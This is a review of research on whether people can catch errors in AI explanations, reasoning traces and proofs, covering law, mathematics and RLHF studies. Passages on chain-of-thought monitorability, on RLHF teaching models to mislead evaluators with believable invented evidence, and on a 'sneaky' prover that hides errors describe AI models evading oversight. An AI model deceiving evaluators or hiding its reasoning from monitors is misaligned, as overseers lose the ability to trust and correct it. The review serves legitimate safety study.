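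Earlier trials also measured the quality of finished work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did help, the weakest students gained most. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks and tested Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. The tool did not increase the number of invented facts or cases in the students' work. This could mean either that the tool made few mistakes or that the students removed them.

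### Practising lawyers and judges

Judges already use generative AI. Avery (2026) gives the example of Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, who in 2023 publicly described using it to help draft judgments. Yet very little of the experimental evidence on AI justifications comes from practising lawyers or judges, and the little that does mostly addresses other questions.

Nielsen and colleagues describe a small test by Norkute and colleagues (2021), in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints for accuracy and style. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI cut the time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83 and increased the employees' trust in the summaries. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary did not save time. Both employees had to hand in acceptable work, but the researchers did not score its quality numerically,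 so it is unclear whether faster checking led to more missed errors.

In a larger field study by Chien and Kim (2024), 202 legal professionals tried language models in their work. They reported being more productive, but the study relied on self-reports and did not measure the quality of their work.

Research on judges has concentrated on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) uses these scores as the main case in its review of how judges work with AI. A score is a very terse form of advice, and judges often depart from it. Nielsen and colleagues report that Virginia judges who received risk scores were more lenient than the scores recommended towards young defendants and less lenient towards black defendants, and that the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. In preliminary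 results from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk score had little effect on judges' decisions. Courts in Travis County, Texas, however, detained fewer people before trial after they began using scores.

These studies show whether judges act on a score, but they can't measure how often judges catch errors, because a judge who releases a defendant with a high score has not necessarily made or corrected a mistake. By contrast, whether a court file contains a signed declaration has a definite answer. The studies also compare decisions made with and without a score, so they don't test the effect of giving reasons for the score.

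Law students are an imperfect substitute for either profession. Nielsen and colleagues cite two studies in which students and judges behaved differently, but the tasks involved deciding cases, where ideology and sympathy can matter more than in searching a file. Experience could also change how people use citations: a court employee who has reviewed hundreds of debt cases may know which page to distrust, or may stop opening the citations after months of correct AI verdicts. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study of their assistant at the court to see how it affects reviews over time.

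## People reading a model's reasoning trace

Unlike a citation to a court file, which leads to a document the AI did not write, a reasoning trace offers only more of the model's own text, often at great length. The trace that Palod and colleagues showed their participants for one calculus problem runs to about 20 short paragraphs. It includes a shortcut, two rounds of checking whether the shortcut is valid, and several statements of the same final answer. A reader might follow all this and find a mistake, or might just be impressed by the apparent effort.

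Three recent experiments asked people to judge models' reasoning traces. The participants were high-school graduates, students recruited in university classes, and crowd workers. None of the experiments recruited doctors, lawyers or other experts to judge reasoning in their own field.

### Traces, summaries and arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues gave each person eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces anyone can read, supplied the answers, four right and four wrong. A second model condensed each trace into a summary of under 250 words. A third wrote the other two kinds of explanation. The one-sided explanation argued for the answer in up to 250 words, and the two-sided explanation gave up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it. About 25 people saw each format, and each person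 earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error-catching rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 15.0 points |
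| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues found that, compared with showing the answer alone, adding the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. This does not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. If the trace had only persuaded people, both rates should have risen. The one-sided explanation fits their conclusion a little better because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by 13.6.

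Compared with the answer alone, the summary raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and rejection of wrong ones by 3.2 points, which contradicts their claim that only the two-sided explanation improved both. On their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the answer alone did worst at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation.

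The data are too thin to prove the opposite claim, that traces inform people. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points for the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers. For acceptance of wrong answers, the interval is −14 to 14 points, so the trace could have made people noticeably better or worse at catching errors. The interval for the gain in discrimination is −4 to 34 points. The true intervals are wider, because each person made eight judgements and those judgements are not independent.

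People were equally accurate with the trace and the two-sided explanation, at 60.4%, and almost equally good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With the two-sided explanation, they were less willing to accept any answer, accepting about 7 fewer of every 100 right answers and 7 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. These differences cancel when half the answers are wrong. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, the two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

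The two-sided explanation looks better than the answer alone. Both groups accepted 57.3% of all answers, but participants who read arguments on both sides accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Again, each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Part of any benefit may have come from a second opinion. The two-sided explanations were written by a model that had not produced the answers and was not told which were right. It could sometimes have spotted R1's real mistakes and put them in the case against, but when R1 was right, it had to imagine mistakes. In the calculus example, the case against a correct answer consists largely of possible slips, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one of the integrals. A careful reader could check that R1 had not made that slip. Readers may therefore have been able to use the quality of the objections to judge whether an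 answer was right, much as outside information helped the AI readers tested by Zhu and colleagues.

In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, two-sided arguments helped far more when the AI was wrong, but that version also removed the AI's recommendation. Palod and colleagues left the AI's answer on the screen, and the error-catching rate rose by only about 7 points. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the contrast suggests much of the German result came from making people choose for themselves. Debate extends the two-sided approach by having two models argue for opposing answers.

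### Readers who already knew the answer

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they then correctly judged the AI's answer. The numbers in brackets are the number of judgements behind each percentage, which the paper doesn't print but which can be worked out from its other figures.

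| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

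The people in this experiment most like experts were those who knew the answer. They did best when shown the answer alone (28 correct judgements out of 35) and worst when shown the trace (7 out of 11) or the two-sided explanation (8 out of 13). This would be an important result if it held up, but two or three more correct judgements in each of the two smaller groups would have closed the gap.

The other two columns are based on more data. In those columns combined, people who did not know the answer judged 47% of cases correctly with the answer alone, slightly worse than chance, and 60% with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. This makes sense, because someone who can't solve the problem has no basis for judging a bare "A", whereas an expert who sees a bare diagnosis can at least compare it with her own. The trace may therefore help only people who have no other evidence, and the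 experiment provides almost no information about people who do.

### Feeling that the trace helped

After each judgement, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Participants who read full traces behaved very differently when they said it had helped than when they said it had not. These counts are again calculated from the published percentages.

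| Full trace | Said it helped | Said it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 62 | 20 of 38 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 51 | 11 of 49 |
| Error-catching rate | 16% | 78% |
| Discrimination | 4 points | 30 points |

When people felt they had understood the trace, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They were much better at telling them apart when they felt they had not understood the trace, and they then rejected most answers. Confusing reasoning was also a weak sign of a wrong answer, since 56% of answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful.

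Participants rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was right, so someone who had already rejected an answer may have been less inclined to call its reasoning helpful. We therefore can't conclude that a feeling of understanding stops people from judging the answer critically. The safer conclusion is that a reader's sense of having followed a trace is a bad reason to trust the answer. Palod and colleagues make a similar point about explanations in general, that the ones people find convincing are not the ones that help them catch errors.

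### Finding the faulty step

Palod and colleagues asked only whether the final answer was right. Finding the faulty step is more useful, because someone can then correct it, and some training methods depend on people grading each step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people could do this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, with 50 participants and six ways of laying out a model's reasoning.

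GPT-5 solved arithmetic word problems, factual questions that combine several documents, and logic puzzles. It solved each problem in six formats: a direct answer, plain steps, several separate attempts with a majority vote, a plan followed by its execution, a chain of smaller questions, and a general template applied to the problem. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that the model solved correctly in all six formats. They then inserted a single mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions and asked participants which step, if any, contained an error.

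| Format | Flawed reasoning noticed | Faulty step found, when the reader chose a step | False alarms on sound reasoning | Voted most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
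| Chain of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Participants noticed more than nine in ten of the flawed solutions in every format, though Lim and colleagues also count "I cannot determine" as noticing. The formats differed in whether people could find the mistake. People found it more often with plain steps than with the plan or the template, by a margin too large to be due to chance even with so few judgements. Plain steps did about as well as the chain of smaller questions, so structure itself is not the problem. The plan may have done poorly because the same error can appear in both the plan and its execution, leaving the reader to guess which counts as the source. The template was also tested on errors in the factual questions, while the plain steps were not, because the researchers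 found it hard to insert clean factual errors into most formats.

Even when readers found the faulty plain step, they misidentified the kind of error in 11 of 21 cases.

The ranking of formats by false-alarm rate could easily be luck, because the rates, which range from 7.7% to 20.8%, come from two to five judgements in most formats. False alarms still matter if the AI is usually right. Suppose 5 of 100 solutions contain an error. A reader who notices 92% of errors will catch four or five of them. She will also flag about 7 sound solutions at a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, and about 20 at 20.8%, so most of her warnings would be false even with the best format in the table.

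People slightly preferred structured formats (13 votes for the plan, 11 for plain steps) even though plain steps worked better, a mismatch that Lim and colleagues emphasise. Participants judged their own performance better than this emphasis suggests, since plain steps received the most votes (16 of 50) for making incorrect steps easy to detect. The mismatch was clearer for the chain of smaller questions, which got the most votes (also 16) for encouraging critical evaluation but had the highest false-alarm rate.

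Participants were most inclined to verify the direct answer before using it in a real decision. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), it averaged 1.84, while the other formats averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. This would be an advantage of short answers if people did look elsewhere for evidence, but the experiment did not test whether they would.

The study's design made errors unusually easy to notice. The solutions averaged about four steps, so readers could check every one. The question also prompted participants to consider that a step might be wrong. Most importantly, each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some flawed and some sound, so they could notice an error just because two solutions disagreed. A doctor reading one long trace has no sound version to compare it with. The rate of over 90% is therefore a poor guide to how often readers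 would notice errors in practice, although the comparison between formats may still be useful.

### Missing steps

The mistakes in that experiment were all things a reader could point to. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) also tested omissions. They showed 800 crowd workers one case each: an image with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict that the behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest contradicted itself, included an invented detail, or skipped an important premise. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

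| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Premise left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details but only 39.4% of the omissions. Some of that 39.4% were probably guessing, since 15.5% also reported an error when the reasoning was sound. Omissions also reduced agreement the least. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and still agreed strongly with the verdict or trusted the system, roughly double the share for the other two flaws.

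A contradiction is visible on the page, and a reader can compare an invented detail with the image. A missing premise is harder to notice because the reader has to know what a complete argument would contain. Expertise should help most here, because a radiologist who reads an argument for pneumonia knows that someone should have considered heart failure. Park and colleagues also recognise that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. If so, those readers did not overlook an error, and the true rate of missed errors is lower than 60%.

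Real reasoning seems to have the same weakness. Park and colleagues used a model to look for these flaws in the reasoning of six models that interpret images, and omissions were by far the most common. Omissions were also the hardest flaw for the models they tested as checkers to detect. With a general instruction to look for errors, a checker found 31% of omissions. When the prompt listed the possible kinds of error, it found 79% with no more false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions raised this to 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Nobody has tested whether a similar checklist would help human readers.

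Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict more (4.08 versus 3.30) and trusted the system more (3.12 versus 1.99) than those who noticed one. Agreement may make people less critical, as Park and colleagues suspect, but finding a flaw could also lead people to disagree. People who disliked the verdict may also have reported their disagreement as an error in the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that agreement causes inattention. Cause and effect are especially hard to separate for moral verdicts, because there is often no settled answer to check against.

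The wording of the reasoning is a cleaner test because the researchers assigned it at random. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the text used words such as "might" and "possibly", 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust. These percentages seem to combine flawed and sound reasoning, so a confident tone may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. If so, it would have made people less willing to report errors but no worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

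### What a reader cannot see in the text

In all three experiments, people judged the reasoning as written. Doing so may be enough to check an answer, but not to learn why the model gave it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers.

An unfaithful trace of this kind contains an omission, the flaw that readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues were worst at noticing. This omission is also harder to find than a missing premise, because the argument for the hinted answer may be complete and plausible at every step, so close reading won't reveal it. The researchers detect the hint's influence by running the model again without it, which a doctor or lawyer reading a single trace can't do. Suppose a model recommends settling a lawsuit because an email in the file said the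 client wanted to settle, but its trace discusses only the case law. A lawyer could check the case law and still not learn that the recommendation depended on the email.

People can't rely on their impression of a text to tell whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 83.0% of cases, participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues said that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, the highest rate for any format. But a different model had written those explanations afterwards, using only the question and the answer. Full traces scored lowest, at 56.5%, although they at least came from the model that produced the answer. The one-sided explanations were tidier and shorter, and readers seem to have mistaken clarity for information about the process.

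An error in a trace does not always mean that the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between the correctness of a trace and the correctness of its answer. A reader who rejects an answer because of a faulty step will therefore sometimes reject a correct one.

### Whether there will be a trace to read

Most people who use commercial models can't see the full trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed developers' documentation, reports that OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's display varies by model, and some of its newest models show no reasoning by default. The summary group in Palod and colleagues' experiment is therefore a better guide to ordinary use than the group that read full traces. A summary is much quicker to read, but it may leave out hesitations and abandoned attempts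 that could warn the reader, and the reader can't see what is missing.

Developers can read the full traces, and many hope to use them to catch models that intend to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended investing in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

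More recent evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that would make traces less useful, which are solving problems without writing any steps and controlling what appears in the trace. Models are better at solving problems without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also help. Later reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase models' control over the trace. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more capable. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction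 to unwritten reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its own tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

This is a worse problem for people monitoring a model's intentions than for a doctor checking a diagnosis. A model that no longer needs written steps can still explain its answer on request, and the doctor can compare the signs it mentions with the scan. But that explanation would resemble the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, and people accepted wrong answers more often with those than with any other format in the study.

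The decline may be avoidable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that made traces more informative about a model's output, including in models whose traces had deteriorated. Bakker and Anwar measured the benefit with automated monitors, so we don't yet know whether a person reading those traces would catch more errors.

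## Grading reasoning steps and training models to be checkable

If people who grade a model's reasoning during training often approve of a certain kind of bad argument, the model will learn to produce more arguments like it. The methods in this section therefore depend on how well people can judge reasoning, and they also change the reasoning that people later judge.

### From step labels to a reward model

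Process supervision means training a model on judgements of each reasoning step. The alternative, outcome supervision, uses only whether the final answer was right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two at OpenAI on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Their process supervision worked as follows:

1. A model built from GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line.
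2. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these labels, so it could estimate the probability that a new step was correct.
4. For each test problem, the first model wrote many solutions, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

The researchers scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the reward model gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the solution scores only 0.16, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Developers can also use such scores as a reward to train the first model further, but Lightman and colleagues used them only to choose between solutions.

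The reward model picked a right solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems and 72.9% of 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams. On the exam questions, a reward model trained on final answers picked a right solution 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer gave the right one 61.3% of the time. Current models do far better on problems like these, but the comparison between the two kinds of training still matters.

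The comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The one trained on final answers had over ten times as many, chosen at random, while the one trained on step labels learned mostly from solutions that looked convincing but reached a wrong answer. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, and training on step labels again worked better. The large reward model supplied the labels for this second test because human labels cost too much.

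Step labels probably help because most steps in a wrong solution are right. Only 14% of the solutions that people labelled reached the right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct. If the training data shows only that a solution failed, the reward model has to infer which step was wrong.

None of these figures measures how many errors the labellers caught. To get the job, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They also knew the right final answer to each problem, so they could tell that a solution with a wrong answer contained a mistake. A doctor reading a model's reasons for a diagnosis doesn't have the right answer to compare it with.

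### Steps small enough to judge and few enough to read

The instructions allowed labellers to rate a step positive or neutral only if its calculations were easy to verify, so a correct step with a difficult calculation was supposed to get a negative label.

The number of steps was also a problem. Lightman and colleagues first had labellers compare several possible next steps at each point in a solution, but found that the labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. They switched to showing one complete solution and ending the task at the first mistake. Even then, the finished dataset contained about 11 labels per solution (800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions).

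An invented example shows how the size of the steps affects the reader. A patient weighs 176 pounds, and her doctor has ordered 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute. The drug comes in a bag with 400 mg dissolved in 500 mL. A model works out how fast the pump should run, and its answer is wrong. Here is its reasoning in three steps:

1. The patient needs 24 mg of the drug an hour.
2. The bag contains 1.6 mg of the drug in each millilitre.
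3. The pump should run at 15 mL an hour.

And here is the same reasoning in twelve:

1. The patient weighs 176 pounds.
2. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.
3. 176 ÷ 2.2 = 80, so she weighs 80 kg.
4. The order is for 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute.
5. 5 × 80 = 400 micrograms a minute.
6. An hour has 60 minutes.
7. 400 × 60 = 24,000 micrograms an hour.
8. 24,000 micrograms is 24 mg.
9. The bag contains 400 mg of the drug.
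10. The bag holds 250 mL of fluid.
11. 400 ÷ 250 = 1.6 mg in each millilitre.
12. 24 ÷ 1.6 = 15, so the pump should run at 15 mL an hour.

The model has misread the size of the bag. The right rate is 30 mL an hour, so the patient would get half the dose she needs.

In the short version, the mistake is inside step 2. The reader can find it only by dividing 400 by 500 herself, and she also has to redo the longer calculation behind step 1, because she doesn't know which step is wrong. In the long version, the mistake is visible at step 10, and she could catch it by glancing at the label on the bag. But it is among eleven steps that are correct or follow correctly from the ones before. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, and one who starts skimming after step 6 may miss it.

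More steps also give the reader more chances to raise a false alarm. If she wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, she will flag about 6% of sound three-step solutions (1 − 0.98³) and 22% of sound twelve-step ones (1 − 0.98¹²). Splitting the reasoning into more steps avoids this increase only if each step becomes so much easier to judge that her false-alarm rate per step falls to about 0.5%. The same arithmetic lowers the reward model's scores for longer solutions. If it gives every step a 98% probability of being correct, a three-step solution scores 0.94 and a twelve-step one 0.78.

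The best size for a step therefore depends on the reader. A nurse who sets up such pumps every day may know at once that 1.6 mg per millilitre is wrong for this bag, and would find most of the twelve steps a waste of time. Layout matters too. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, readers located errors more reliably in plain steps than in a plan followed by its execution.

### Step labels without human labellers

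Human step labels are expensive, especially when the labeller must be an expert, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common one, in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed after step 4 but only 2 of 16 after step 5, step 5 is probably a mistake. OmegaPRM, the system in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), uses a tree search to produce such labels at scale.

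These labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step will look good if the model later repairs the mistake, and a correct step towards a difficult proof may look bad because few attempts reach the end. The method also needs a final answer that a program can check, which is rare in medicine and law.

Reward models trained on step labels have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that these models usually failed on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and did worse than language models that simply criticised each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned judge of steps, like a learned judge of answers, can be gamed. It adds that for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many actions, it is often unclear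 whether a single action was correct.

### What happens when approval is the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual way to train chatbots on people's preferences. A reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can make the chatbot better at writing wrong answers that people approve of.

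*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

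The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model when a program passed its two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly written simple tests. The table shows results before and after training, with the error-catching rates calculated from the row above them.

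| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, chatbot preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Error-catching rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |
| Rise in approval of all answers | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

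The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. After the first kind of training, evaluators in the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

This is worse than the result in many of the earlier experiments, where explanations made people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistaken judgements by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, almost all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. By the same calculation, people also became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in both versions of the reading task.

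Wen and colleagues found that before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Training on approval therefore seems to remove the self-contradictions that alerted readers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

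The trained model's programs were harder to read than the original model's, with fewer separate, named parts, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set, yet it passed every test its evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the missed errors.

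The programming result is less surprising given that the researchers had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The reading task's passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too long to read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Both models were small even for 2024. An expert with more time might have caught more errors, although a busy doctor may not have more than three minutes either.

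When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, acceptance of wrong answers rose far less. The reading model's arguments then often failed to convince evaluators, who tended to say they were unsure.

### Training a strong model to satisfy a weaker checker

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when evaluating these solutions as when evaluating those the model wrote after less training.

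To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept. In the sneaky role, it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier will also accept. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples that include the prover's work from earlier rounds.
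2. The prover then practises both roles against this verifier.

The prover's reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If *V*′ is above zero, the prover receives *V*′ when the solution fits the prover's role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) and −*V*′ when it doesn't. If *V*′ is zero or below, the prover receives −1, so an unconvincing solution is penalized even if its answer is right.

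In the ideal outcome, which real models only approach, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. The researchers call this completeness. The verifier also rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including one that is trying to cause errors, which they call soundness.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over time. In one late solution, it calculated how much paint three rooms needed. It correctly added up 1,150 square feet, but then divided by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps followed correctly from that error.

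In the main human test, 75 people judged solutions from the helpful prover and from the model trained only for correct answers, with 45 seconds for each. They made 15,983 judgements, after the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. They were faster and more accurate on solutions from later rounds of the game. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those it had written before training, even though it now solved many more problems. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the rise in accuracy means that people were better able to tell them apart.

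The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. The paper reports that people found them harder to catch in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Tiredness could explain it, and the researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

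The game also worked well only when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions became hard to read, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. A small model is only a stand-in for a human reader, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the benefit carried over to people. They tested this on easy problems with known answers, so the benefit may not extend to a doctor reading about a difficult diagnosis.

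Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem however it likes and training another to turn its work into a readable proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea with a "translator" that rewrites a fixed model's solutions so that a weaker model can check them. The rewritten solution need not reflect how the first model found its answer, so it is of little use for detecting bad intentions. Leaving the original reasoning alone may help with that, since Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to please a reader could teach it to hide its intentions.

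### Proofs that a machine checks

In all of these methods, a longer justification means more work for the reader. Mathematicians can avoid most of that work by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand in a field where nobody can personally verify every result they rely on. Writing such proofs used to take a great deal of expert labour, but Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers this way.

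A human reader can then check a million-line proof with almost no effort, provided that the software is sound and the final statement means what the reader thinks it means.

Some, but not all, of the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came with this kind of support. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an internal AI model produced the manuscripts, which covered 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

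A person can easily overlook a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean would reject any step that depended on it. Still, the withdrawals are weak evidence of how much safer the manuscripts with code are. All three stem from a single mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake was more likely than not to occur in that group even if code made no difference.

Code beside a paper also doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked the paper's main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the Xena post on the 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with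 Lean code could easily think Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture. Xena therefore recommends several tests for AI-written code, which nobody had yet carried out systematically on OpenAI's release.

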